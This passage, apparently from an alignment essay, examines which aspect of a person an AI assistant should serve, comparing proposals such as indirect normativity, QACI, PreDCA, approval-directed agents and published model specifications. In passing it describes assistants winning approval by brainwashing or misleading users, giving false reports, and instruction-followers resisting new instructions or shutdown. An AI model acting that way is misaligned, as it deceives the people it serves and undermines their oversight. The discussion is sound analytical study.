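Shemmer argues that Ana's advisor can't reasonably want Ana to want something that it would be irrational for Ana to want. The advisor therefore has to consider how Ana could rationally come to want it, which depends on what information the advisor could reliably convey to her. If no explanation would give Ana a good reason to love an obscure quartet, the advisor can't reasonably want her to love it, however wonderful it is. This restriction makes the advice easier to recognize as Ana's own, but it also leaves much of the advisor's knowledge unused.

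### Different procedures, different selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that there is one idealized self to describe. Correcting Fred about the boxes is easy because he already has a clear goal, and idealization only helps him achieve it. Most people have conflicting desires, habits and principles, so idealization has to determine what their goals are. Dorsey similarly argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked the very different roles it can play.

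According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, typical idealizers think the idealized response makes something valuable for Ana rather than detecting a value that was already there. On this view, the developers can't choose the procedure most likely to discover what Ana should value, because there is no independent fact to check its answer against.

Even the order in which Ana learns things could matter. We can illustrate this with a rule Carroll and colleagues use for how a player's tastes change in a cooking game, where doing a task makes the player like it more. Let *w* be the weight Ana gives to solitude over company, between 0 and 1 and starting at 0.5, and suppose she reads two persuasive books. The book in favor of solitude changes *w* to ½(1 + *w*), and the book in favor of company changes it to ½*w*.

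- **Solitude first:** 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375
- **Company first:** 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

She has read the same books in both cases, but she ends up preferring company in one and solitude in the other. If she keeps rereading them alternately, *w* settles into a cycle between about 0.67 and 0.33, so her answer still depends on which book she read last. If she instead averaged all her readings with equal weight, the order would not matter. Which rule better describes real people is a question for psychology, and the answer may vary with the topic.

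Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. In one, the developers choose it without consulting Ana's attitudes, and full information is the strongest candidate. But Ana can't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake just by learning facts about the world. A fully informed version of her might also be unrecognizable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light and can't explain to the present Carlsmith why they are good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the idea that the standard for a person's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. It is hard to see how the wishes of Carlsmith's imagined self could meet that condition.

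The developers could instead use whatever procedure Ana now favors. But she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about the cello, and this approach would also make her current opinion about procedures the one opinion she couldn't be wrong about. Carlsmith asks why such higher-level attitudes should have priority at all. Fred's hatred and his wish to be rid of it are both desires, so giving priority to the wish needs a justification.

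Or they could use the procedure that Ana would choose if she were idealized. That is circular, because they would already need a procedure for idealizing her to find out what she would choose. They could require only that the resulting Ana approve of the procedure that produced her, but this is too easy to satisfy, because someone who brainwashes Ana into loving paperclips can also make her approve of the brainwashing.

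Like "the part of Ana that thinks", "Ana's idealized self" therefore has many possible referents, even though it seems to name one thing. Neither Ana's actual attitudes nor the facts about the world clearly determine which one is meant.

### Is agreement enough?

A defender can answer that the developers don't need to select one candidate, because many candidates might agree about at least some things, and the assistant could act on those. Carlsmith takes this reply seriously. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, even if those selves disagreed about nearly everything else.

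Suppose the developers run 20 procedures on a model of Ana, varying what she learns, in what order, and whom she talks to. All 20 resulting versions of her reject spending her savings on lottery tickets. Seventeen want her to practice the cello, and nine want her to quit her job. The assistant could refuse to buy the tickets, suggest the cello, and say nothing about the job.

The count of 17 means little by itself, because the developers chose the 20 procedures. If they added ten more that began with a book about the pleasures of television, support for the cello might fall from 85 percent to 60. Unanimity among very different procedures is more informative, because no single choice about how to idealize Ana would explain it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an AI should require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

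Relying on unanimity has the same drawback as ParetoUD. A single dissenting version of the person can stop the assistant, and dissent is more likely when the procedures are more varied. The developers could exclude procedures that look like brainwashing, but they would then be using their own judgment about what counts as legitimate persuasion, and they had hoped the idealized self would supply that judgment.

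Ana might also hear the verdict and reject it. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should normally give way, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere. He doesn't apply this rule to a very powerful AI. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway, Yudkowsky wouldn't call that help. Carlsmith gives the actual person more authority. He thinks that even if every procedure led to the same idealized self, this would be one more fact for Ana to respond to, and she could refuse to follow that self.

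If Ana can refuse, the assistant's influence on her matters again. An assistant with the goal of getting her to accept the verdict could keep influencing her until she did. It could also change the verdict by changing her, since the procedures start from her state of mind. If the developers rerun the procedures every month, two months of watching television may change Ana enough that the procedures produce an idealized Ana who is glad to have given up the cello. The developers could prevent this by always using the state of mind they recorded at the beginning, but then nothing Ana learned or decided for herself afterward would count unless the procedures had predicted it.

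## How do existing proposals for pointing an AI at a person choose?

One way to stop an assistant from changing its own target is to start from a fixed record of the person. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses a mathematical model of one human brain for this record. Later designers have identified the person by a file she received, her part in creating the AI, or her place in a conversation. None of these designers appears to use the term "qua problem", but each had to choose an aspect of the person. We can read each proposal as a causal link plus a description of what the link should lead to.

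### A brain on record

Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure for working out its values instead of a list of them. *Indirect decision theory*, a post on Arbital, gives a simple version. The utility of a possible world *w* is

U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection.

Christiano's formalization replaces the words "I" and "idealized process" with mathematics. The developers collect detailed data about one person's brain and model her with the simplest program that reproduces the data. They then define an imaginary environment in which the model has powerful computers and as much time as it needs. The AI's utility function is whatever the model eventually decides on.

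Nobody has to run this process. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. The hope is that an AI could reason about the answer well enough to act on it.

If Ana were the subject, her brain scan would be the causal link, and the simplicity rule and the imaginary environment would be the description. Together they select an idealized self, starting from her brain rather than her whole body.

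*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that choosing what to leave out of the model is already an ethical decision. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so the developers might leave it out. But being able to go hungry also helps people sympathize with others, so perhaps the model should feel hunger but make no decisions while hungry. The blogger thinks best on a walk or face down on a couch, and the developers would have to decide whether to model that too, and how many centuries of reflection are enough.

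This is a good objection to the view that the mathematics makes the proposal neutral about values. It doesn't establish that the result would depend heavily on such choices. The post says only that this is easy to imagine, and allows that a model might settle on the same moral views in the long run.

A deeper difficulty is that, if the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces Ana's scan data may describe the whole universe and then specify where in it to look. Christiano had already described this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct description of her brain takes 10¹⁴ bits, while the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the location of the scan take 10⁶. The rule would choose the second program, which is shorter by a factor of 100 million.

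That program reproduces the scan perfectly, but it doesn't single out Ana. It contains her brain, the scanner and the hospital, and the location it gives could be the scanner's memory. To put "her" in the imaginary environment, developers would still have to say which part of the program she is. This is the question of depth again (which link in a causal chain a term refers to), and here a preference for simplicity favors the wrong link.

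The same post also warns that if a much more powerful agent were simulating Ana, it could control the model's output by changing her surroundings without her noticing.

Christiano claimed only that his formalization was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

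### A file and the week that follows

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI, avoids modeling a brain separately. The letters stand for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A person receives a large file of random data, which serves as the question. Some time later, perhaps a week, she produces a second file, the answer. The AI's objective depends on what she would have written if the first file had contained something else:

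A(*q*) = the contents of the answer file, if the question file had contained *q*.

The developers might let *q* be a request to work out what the AI should do. One week isn't long for that, so Ana can end the week by writing a new question, with her notes included, for herself to answer in another hypothetical week. A chain of 5,200 weeks would give her a century of work. Each week would begin with the same Ana, who knows about the earlier weeks only from the notes, so she would have less opportunity to change beyond recognition than a model that reflected for a century without a break. She could also make less progress on anything too hard to explain in notes.

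The causal link in QACI is the question file, which is random so that the AI can find it. A gigabyte holds 8 billion bits, so the chance that an unrelated gigabyte would match the file is 1 in 2 to the power of 8 billion. But randomness doesn't distinguish the file from a copy. If Ana's computer automatically backs up the file, the same data exist in two places. Putting a new question in the backup wouldn't change what Ana reads, so she would write the same answer whatever the question was. Leake would rely on simplicity to choose between possible locations, but the backup's location might be simpler than the original's.

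QACI doesn't require anyone to decide whether hunger belongs in the model, because Ana spends the week in her own body and gets hungry as usual. But its definition refers to whatever turns one file into the other, without mentioning Ana. That includes her, her books, her computer and anyone who phones her. If her brother wrote the answer at her desk, the objective would refer to his judgment. To exclude him, Leake would have to add a description of Ana, or the developers would have to keep him out of the room.

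### Agents in the AI's past

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") uses a different causal link. A precursor is an agent whose behavior affected whether the AI would exist or run. If Ana started the program, she is a precursor, but so are the engineers who wrote it and perhaps Ana's mother.

The AI therefore needs a description of the user to sort the precursors, for instance by how capable they are and how closely they are connected to the AI. It then infers what the user wants and helps her get it. Because a precursor has to act before the AI starts, the AI can't create a more convenient principal afterward.

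Kosoy's method of inferring wants is interesting because it provides the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said behavior can't supply. She assumes, roughly, that people are good at getting what they want. In simplified form, the weight of a possible utility function *U* is proportional to

2^(−K(*U*)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by *U* as the user did),

where K(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. A utility function gets more weight if it is simple, and if few random ways of behaving would have satisfied it as well as the user's actual behavior.

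This rule deals well with two of the absurd hypotheses about Ana. If she wanted to avoid whatever she picks, almost any random policy would have done at least as well as she did, so the denominator is about 1 and the hypothesis gets no boost. The same is true if she wants nothing, because all policies are equally good.

Ana's Friday noodles are a harder case. Suppose that she chooses between noodles and pasta every night for ten weeks, picking noodles on the ten Fridays and pasta on the other sixty nights. Suppose also that the random policies choose by coin toss each night.

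- **She wants pasta every night.** Ana did this on 60 nights out of 70. About one coin-tosser in 2.5 billion would do at least as well.
- **She wants noodles on Fridays and pasta otherwise.** Ana did this every time. About one coin-tosser in 1.2 × 10²¹ would match her.

The second hypothesis's boost is therefore about 470 billion times as large as the first's. The first could make up for this only if its description were at least 39 bits shorter, and "except noodles on Fridays" might take fewer bits than that. So in this example the AI would conclude that Ana's craving is part of what she wants. The gap would shrink if many of the random policies had weekly routines, since more of them would match her by luck. But the example shows how assuming that people are competent can lead an AI to treat a regular lapse as a goal.

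PreDCA's bearer is an abstract agent, a process that makes decisions, so it is closer to Parfit's thinking part than to Olson's animal. PreDCA's standard is whatever goal best explains the agent's behavior. This resembles revealed preferences on Gabriel's list, though Kosoy's rule about simplicity and competence does more than infer wants directly from choices.

### Who judges the plan?

Christiano later proposed building AI systems that choose each action based on a person's approval, instead of pursuing a long-term goal. In *Approval directed agents*, the AI takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly if he thought about it at length.

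Hugh's rating can be hypothetical, so it differs from ordinary momentary approval. Christiano allows the imagined Hugh to have powerful computers, hindsight, many assistants and very long periods of time. This makes the standard closer to the judgment of an idealized self, but Hugh judges only a single action now, not what the world should ultimately be like. Applied to Ana, the standard would be what she would want the assistant to do about tonight's dinner if she had a very long time to think about it.

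Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, defends such agents but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the algorithms Christiano had suggested for building them. Byrnes starts from a distinction that Abram Demski drew in 2018. An AI that maximizes the evaluation a human will give afterward can score well by brainwashing her, but if she evaluates the plan beforehand, brainwashing gets a low score because she hasn't been brainwashed yet.

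In the cello example, an assistant that aims at Ana's later evaluation would replace her practice with television. Ana would reject that plan if she judged it now.

A real person couldn't judge every plan, though. Byrnes points out that one human going about his day considers several plans per second, and that useful AI labor would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI's plans would also be expressed in terms of its own world model, which people can't easily read. So the AI needs a learned substitute for the human judge.

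Byrnes finds a precedent in human pride. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress the real Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh's reaction to it, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. Byrnes attributes this to an innate human drive that he hypothesizes and calls Approval Reward. He grants that Alex may deceive Hugh anyway if other motives are stronger.

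He leaves two problems open. The substitute may diverge from the person it is meant to imitate. It may also be unable to evaluate ideas that the person wouldn't understand, such as a step in a technology that nobody has invented yet.

The human example makes the first problem look more serious. Byrnes notes that Alex is affected by what he believes Hugh values, whether or not Hugh really values it. In the comments under the post, Byrnes adds that the admired figure could be Jesus or a cartoon character. A cartoon character can't correct anyone's idea of what it would approve of. One commenter worried that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for aligning AI and was only trying to understand one thing that human brains can do.

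This is a problem of reference for an assistant that is supposed to serve Ana. An imagined Ana who began as a copy of the real one could keep guiding the assistant long after the two had diverged. We might then say that the assistant has an objective about Ana but false beliefs about what she approves of, or that its objective is about a character loosely based on her. The developers would want the first, and would presumably need to keep updating the imagined Ana from the real one.

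The developers would also have to decide which Ana the AI imitates. On Friday at six, the current Ana craves noodles and approves of them, and no one has manipulated her. Using the current person as judge rules out plans that change her approval, but it doesn't correct the approval she already has. Christiano's version, in which she thinks at length, might correct it, but the developers would again have to choose a procedure for idealizing her.

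Judging one action at a time can also miss a gradual change. Suppose each evening of television lowers Ana's score for the cello by 0.2, and she thinks a relaxing night is worth it. After 25 such evenings, her score has fallen from 6 to 1. A judge who saw a plan for all 25 would probably reject it, but an assistant that never made such a plan could reach the same result by proposing one evening at a time.

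### Principals defined by role

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, identifies principals by role, because companies that deploy chatbots can't scan each customer's brain and often don't know who is typing. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals who build products on Claude) and users (those who talk to Claude). Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on what they are doing in the conversation, not on who they are, so one person can be both.

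The causal link is the channel through which a message arrives, and the role is a description that different people can fit at different times. "The user" works like "the woman who holds this account" in the descriptive theory of names. If Ana's brother borrows her tablet, he becomes the user and the assistant should help him. That is sensible for a public product, but it could go wrong if the assistant plans his dinner using what it remembers about Ana's blood pressure and her dislike of fish.

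Having fixed the bearer by role, Anthropic doesn't choose one standard. It lists several things for Claude to attend to:

- **Immediate desires** are what the person wants from this particular request, read neither too literally nor too liberally.
- **Final goals** are the deeper aims behind the request.
- **Background desiderata** are standards the person would expect a good answer to meet without mentioning them.
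- **Autonomy** is the person's right to make decisions about matters within their own purview.
- **Wellbeing** includes the user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests.

When Ana asks for the noodles, her immediate desire is noodles, and her final goal may be a comforting end to a bad week. She would expect the order to go to her current address. Her autonomy is a reason to order what she asked for, and her wellbeing is a reason to at least mention the salt. Anthropic mostly relies on the model's judgment to weigh these, and the constitution gives no formula. One passage does use something like an idealized self, treating reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

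This list avoids the mistake of reducing a person to one number, but the text alone doesn't determine what the model does on Friday. One version of the model might order the noodles with a comment about salt, another might suggest the pasta first, and either could be defended as following the constitution. The weighting that training produces will determine which standard the model uses.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also assigns authority by role. Its "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. Quoted text and text the model finds on a web page have no authority by default. If a restaurant's website contains the sentence "Ana would like the large noodles", the assistant should treat it as information, not as a request from Ana, even though it names her.

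Within these limits, OpenAI wants the model to follow both the wording of an instruction and the intention behind it, which correspond to the first two items on Gabriel's list. OpenAI also rules out flattery, and wants the model to help with the user's real goals without imposing an agenda of its own. The rule against flattery would count against an assistant that blamed her brother for their quarrel just to please her. It offers less guidance on the noodles, since ordering what someone sincerely asks for isn't flattery. If her craving is the intention behind the instruction, following that intention means ordering the noodles.

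### From the document to the model

A company can describe the right aspect of a person and still train on a different one. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) separates three steps. Developers start with a high-level idea, such as helpfulness. They then write a detailed specification, which other people can read and criticize. Finally, they produce a "trainable encoding", the data and prompts the system learns from, which is the last point at which humans influence the target.

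His example of a missing step is Anthropic's early work on training an assistant to be helpful and harmless. The researchers had the idea but wrote no specification. They first trained a preference model on public data from sites such as Reddit and StackExchange, then trained it to predict how crowd workers ranked the assistant's answers. The encoding therefore determined what "helpful" meant.

Anthropic's original constitution was encoded differently. AI models repeatedly used its written principles to revise and rank answers, and the training used those revisions and rankings, along with some human rankings of helpfulness. The principles therefore directly influenced the data. But a model's judgment about whether an answer respects a principle is still a judgment about the answer, made when the model reads it.

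Suppose Ana's developers write "serve the user's final goals" and then pay strangers to pick the better of two replies to a message like hers. The specification refers to Ana's final goals, but the encoding records which reply a stranger briefly preferred, so both the source and the aspect have changed. The developers could narrow the gap by showing the strangers what Ana said a month later, but the specification doesn't require this.

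Juggins also classifies targets by who can change them:

- **Static targets** are fixed once and for all.
- **Semi-static targets** come from an updating procedure that humans specify once and the AI then follows. Juggins puts Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition here.
- **Fully dynamic targets** stay under continuing human control, though people may need the AI's help to understand a world that has become too complicated for them.

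An assistant that follows instructions has a dynamic target, but Juggins observes that the target becomes static in practice if nobody ever asks the assistant to change it. The target also becomes static if a company's training methods stop working on a more capable system, because the system would keep the last target it was successfully trained to have.

Christiano's brain model is static under this classification because the scan never changes. An agent guided by Hugh's current approval could be dynamic if the developers kept the substitute up to date. The governing documents are also dynamic, but the companies control them. Juggins argues that whoever sets the target holds the power in such a system. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the Model Spec's rules and the model's behavior, and some of their feedback influenced the text. Ana might have been one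 of them, but she mostly can't tell her assistant which aspect of her should count, even though she can tell it what she wants for dinner.

### Aligning with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than assigning a role to the principal. They want the people an AI system affects to negotiate among themselves the standard for its role. A general assistant would have to meet the standard of a good assistant, while a tool with a narrow job would only have to meet the criteria for that job.

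Part of their argument is that a single person's values may not fit on one scale. People build preferences out of reasons and values when they have to choose, and they may have no settled way of trading one value for another. Learning a reward function therefore suits only narrow tasks in which people will make such trades. For other tasks, they suggest representing preferences with several scores and leaving two options unranked when neither does at least as well on every score.

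Without weights, an assistant couldn't rank any two of the four dinners, because none is at least as good as another on all four standards. It therefore couldn't rule any of them out. A good human assistant might then ask Ana a question, or give priority to what she has said she cares about. The role of assistant provides a reason for choosing among the dinners that a sum of scores doesn't.

It could also give the wrong answer for Ana in particular. Suppose patients' groups, doctors and developers agree that a good assistant always warns people with high blood pressure about salty food. Ana has known about salt for years and finds the warnings humiliating, so an assistant that keeps warning her would treat her badly even though it meets the agreed standard. The stakeholders could add that a good assistant respects how each person wants to be treated, which seems right. But then the standard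 refers to Ana's own attitudes, and someone has to specify which ones.

### The proposals compared

The precisely defined proposals mostly try to specify the person and the standard in advance, while the documents for deployed models specify a role and leave much of the standard to judgment.

| Proposal | Causal link | Added description | Aspect selected | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
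| Christiano's indirect normativity | Data from a brain scan | The simplest program that fits, reflecting in an imaginary environment | Idealized self, starting from the brain | The simplest program describes the universe and points to the scanner |
| Leake's QACI | A random file that the person receives | What the answer file would contain if the question had been different | The person's reflective work over an interval, together with her surroundings | The AI changes a backup copy that nobody reads |
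| Kosoy's PreDCA | The person's part in the AI's coming to run | A test for which precursor is the user, and an assumption that she is competent | The goal that best explains her past behavior | A craving that returns every Friday counts as a goal |
| *Approval directed agents* | Evidence about how the overseer rates actions | The rating he would give after long thought | Idealized approval of a single action | Many acceptable actions add up to a change he would have rejected |
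| Byrnes's version | Experience from which the AI learns an imagined judge | The current person, judging plans before the AI acts | Present approval of a plan | The imagined judge drifts away from the real person |
| Anthropic's constitution | Messages in a conversation | The role of operator or user | Several standards at once, from immediate desires to wellbeing | Two models weigh the standards differently and both seem to comply |
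| OpenAI's Model Spec | Messages with different levels of authority | The intention behind an instruction, within OpenAI's rules | Instructions and intentions | The intention is itself a craving |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Negotiation among the people affected | The ideal of a good assistant | A standard for the role, not an aspect of one person | The agreed standard requires warnings that this user finds humiliating |
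| Juggins's three steps | The data and prompts used in training | A written specification | Whichever aspect the developers specify | Strangers' quick rankings replace the user's deeper aims |

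## Is pointing at a person still easier than specifying human values?

Most of these designers hoped to direct an AI at a person so that they would not have to write down what is good. It is hard to say whether this is easier, because directing an AI at Ana could mean several tasks.

### Two versions of the claim

Christiano separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants from the problem of "figuring out which thing is right", which he leaves to the AI. To decide whether to ask Ana if she prefers apples or oranges, her assistant would weigh how much the choice matters to her, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. Christiano says that the first problem is narrower than others that go by the same name, but he doesn't say that it is easy.

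Seth Herd (2024) makes the comparison directly in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Herd proposes a system whose central goal is to follow its principal's instructions as she meant them, and to check with her before doing anything consequential. The system tries to learn what she tends to mean by her words, not what she wants deep down. Herd compares it to a good employee who is quite certain that the boss longs for a vacation but still asks before arranging a month's cover.

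He thinks this is easier than giving an AI human values because nobody would have to solve ethics first. People could decide what they want as they went along and tell the system to stop. They could also instruct it to be honest about its goals and use its answers to correct the developers' mistakes. This argument assumes that AI takes months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability, which would leave time to ask questions and re-engineer the system.

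In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd considers instruction-following harder than he first thought, but "still probably easier than full value alignment". One problem is that a system trained to carry out its last instruction has a reason to prevent a new one, because a new one would stop it from finishing. Herd suggests making it prioritize the next instruction instead. But then it has a reason to resist shutdown, so he adds a higher-ranking rule to shut down on request, and admits that this ranking feels like "a clumsy hack". Another problem is how the system should identify its principal if she dies, someone impersonates her, or several principals disagree. He also worries about powerful AIs in the hands of many different people, and about developers who mix instruction-following with other training goals.

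### The objection

The qua problem gives rise to the following objection:

1. A causal link to Ana doesn't determine which aspect of her an objective is about.
2. To determine it, the developers need a description.
3. The available descriptions sometimes call for different actions.
4. In choosing a description, the developers therefore decide which of Ana's responses or interests an AI should serve when they conflict.
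5. That is a question of value.
6. So developers can't point an AI at a person without answering a question of value.

Herd's proposal illustrates step 4. He wants the system to care about what its principal has said, what she would say now and what she will say later. Suppose Ana says in January, "Don't let me order noodles," and in March she says, "Order the noodles." The assistant can't follow both. It would serve her craving if it followed the latest instruction, and the aim she has had for years if it let her earlier instruction bind her.

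Choosing a description for convenience does not avoid step 5. If designers have the assistant follow whatever Ana typed last because that is easy to log, they still commit it to serving her cravings, even if they never considered whether it should.

The objection shows only that pointing at a person isn't neutral about values. Developers could still answer one question of value and leave thousands to Ana. For example, a lawyer who follows her client's instructions rather than the client's interests has taken a position on autonomy, but she needs no view on whether the client should sell his house. Whether pointing at a person is easier than specifying human values depends on how much work it takes to choose the description.

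### Can the description be short?

The length of a phrase doesn't show how much specification it needs, though pointing at a person may need very little. "What Ana means by her instructions" is six words long, shorter than any list of human values could be, but the phrase "human values" is only two. Both are short because they rely on a reader who already understands them. Juggins counts "obedience", like "human values", as a high-level idea that developers still have to turn into a detailed specification.

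That specification would have to cover jokes, slips of the tongue and instructions that Ana gives when she is furious. In *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Joe Rogero (2025) points out that every instruction in ordinary language is somewhat ambiguous. An AI told to "optimize this processor" isn't told how far to go or at what cost. It can use its own judgment, which has to match what its developers would endorse, or it can ask. The answer will contain new ambiguities, so the AI also has to judge when to stop asking.

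A better defense is that people can check this kind of specification more easily. If Ana asks for a quiet table and the assistant books one beside the kitchen, she can correct it that evening, and most people who heard her request would agree about what she meant. Nobody is in a similar position to correct an AI's mistaken idea of human flourishing, and the mistake might take decades to show.

This advantage applies mainly to Ana's intentions, since she can't easily confirm what a better-informed version of herself would want. Rogero suggests that one person's idealized values might even be harder to specify than everyone's, because developers would also have to pick out "this particular conscious mind". He allows that this extra step might be relatively easy.

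### Does a language model already have the concept?

Developers may not need to spell out the description if the model already understands it. A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that language models have learned what people mean from trillions of words of human text, and so "handle natural language pointers just fine". Herd estimated in 2024 that models understood what people meant more than 90 percent of the time, and newer models presumably do better.

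But this helps with human values too. The reader who made the argument wanted to point a model at what humanity would collectively want if people were smarter and better informed, which is much more ambitious than following one person's instructions. A commenter under Herd's 2025 post likewise thinks language models understand human values well and have more trouble applying them consistently. If so, the two targets are closer in difficulty than Herd's title suggests.

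Understanding English also doesn't remove its ambiguities. English speakers use "what Ana wants" for both her craving and her long-held aim, and a model that has learned the phrase from them will do the same.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes how a system directed at a concept it represents only vaguely may do the right things for a while. As it learns finer distinctions, its target could generalize in several ways. Ana's assistant might start with a single concept of what she wants, and later learn to tell her cravings, habits and commitments apart. Its original objective wouldn't determine which of the three to pursue.

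### What are Ana's preferences about?

Even if the assistant's objective did refer to Ana's stable preferences, the assistant would still have to work out what those preferences are about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. People care about many things that they infer but don't directly observe, which statisticians call latent variables. The problem is to say what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.

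*The pointers problem distilled*, an online explanation, gives the example of depression, a concept that helps us predict how someone will feel and work out how to help, but that an AI might not have.

Suppose Ana wants her friend Marta to be less depressed. The assistant predicts Marta's behavior from two scores, one for poor sleep and one for loss of enjoyment, both 8 out of 10. A pill would reduce the sleep score to 2 and leave the other at 8, and joining a choir would do the reverse. In everyone Ana has known, the two rose and fell together, so she has never had to decide how much each contributes to depression. If depression is the average of the two scores, the pill and the choir help equally. If it is the worse of the two, neither helps. If it is mainly loss of enjoyment, the choir is better.

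Sometimes a person's concept matches nothing in the world. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* gives the example of an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. A plain "no" might lead him to conclude that their suffering doesn't matter. To help him, whoever answers has to guess what he cares about and translate his question into terms that fit the world. One commenter doubts that a modern replacement such as "moral status" is any less confused than "soul".

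A list of human values would have the same problem, since it would probably mention health, friendship and suffering. The advantage of pointing at Ana is that the assistant can postpone the translation until it knows more, and can ask her about Marta.

The pointers problem also affects some aspects of Ana more than others. An assistant that aims at her approval doesn't need to translate "depression", because it succeeds whenever she is pleased with its report on Marta, even if the report is false. It avoids the problem only because its objective leaves out Marta, the person Ana cares about.

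### How much does it help that the candidates usually agree?

On the evening of the lentil soup, every standard favored the same dinner. If 49 evenings out of 50 are like that, the developers might reasonably accept an occasional bad dinner, because the harm is small and Ana would usually notice it.

This is less reassuring when an assistant considers more options. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 would win Ana's highest approval by misleading her. An assistant that considers ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, but an assistant that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one and, if it aims at her approval, choose it. So the standards could give the same result for nearly every plan and still differ on the one the assistant carries out. The experiments with simulated users showed that training can also teach a model to treat rare exceptions differently.

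Rival accounts of human values usually agree too, since hardly any of them imply that Ana should be poisoned. Still, one person's cravings, preferences and considered judgments come from the same life and memories, so they may well conflict less often than the values of different people.

### Can the assistant stay uncertain?

If the developers don't know which standard is right, the assistant could look for an option that does reasonably well on all of them. Commenters under *The Pointer Resolution Problem* suggest two ways of doing this. One is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. For the four dinners described earlier, this gives a tie between the pasta and the fish, which both have a lowest score of 4. The other is to add the logarithms of the scores, which gives the same ranking as multiplying them:

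- **Noodles:** 9 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108
- **Pasta:** 5 × 8 × 4 × 4 = 640
- **Fish:** 4 × 7 × 6 × 9 = 1,512
- **Stew:** 2 × 4 × 9 × 5 = 360

The fish clearly wins. Multiplying scores has an advantage over adding them, because doubling every score on one standard leaves the ranking unchanged, so nobody has to decide how many points of approval equal one point of health. The developers still have to decide which standards to include and what counts as zero on each. The commenter who suggested logarithms also suspected that an AI would face far too many possible interpretations to keep track of.

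The assistant could also ask. In an assistance game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI does well by learning about it from what she says and does.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this model to language-based assistants. Their assistant considers several hypotheses θ about the user's intent, and updates its belief in each after an answer:

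new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(answer | question, θ).

It asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user of reading and answering it. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions using other researchers' method, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. When users could easily correct it afterward, it often inferred that asking first was pointless. Standard reasoning models, by contrast, asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

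### An answer is also a momentary response

The formula depends on P(answer | question, θ), which is an assumption about how the user answers. Suppose Ana writes "sort out dinner" at six on a Friday. The assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the noodles are what she wants, in whatever sense its designers intended, and a 40 percent chance that the pasta is. The right dinner is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 4, and a question costs 1. If the assistant orders noodles without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. The value of asking depends on how it expects her to answer:

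| Assumption about Ana's Friday answers | P("noodles") if she wants noodles | P("noodles") if she wants pasta | Belief in noodles after she says "noodles" | Value of asking, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They report what she wants | 95% | 5% | 97% | 8.7 |
| They mostly report her craving | 95% | 90% | 61% | 6.7 |

The assistant should ask Ana under the first assumption, but under the second it should order the noodles without asking, because it would learn almost nothing from her answer. She might give the same answer in both cases, but whether an answer of "noodles" when she is hungry is good evidence of what she wants depends on what "wants" means here. An answer is a momentary response, like a rating, so the assistant needs some account of which responses count before it can learn from one.

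Recent work on assistance games relies on such accounts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an AI can infer from a person's action depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done in other cases. It also assumes that she knows the objective, whereas Ana doesn't know about her wheat intolerance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for imperfect choices by sorting people into types that combine a taste with a degree of rationality. This would let an assistant treat an answer given while hungry as a mistake, but the designers have to supply the types. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change over time, but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so asking her a question can't change what she wants.

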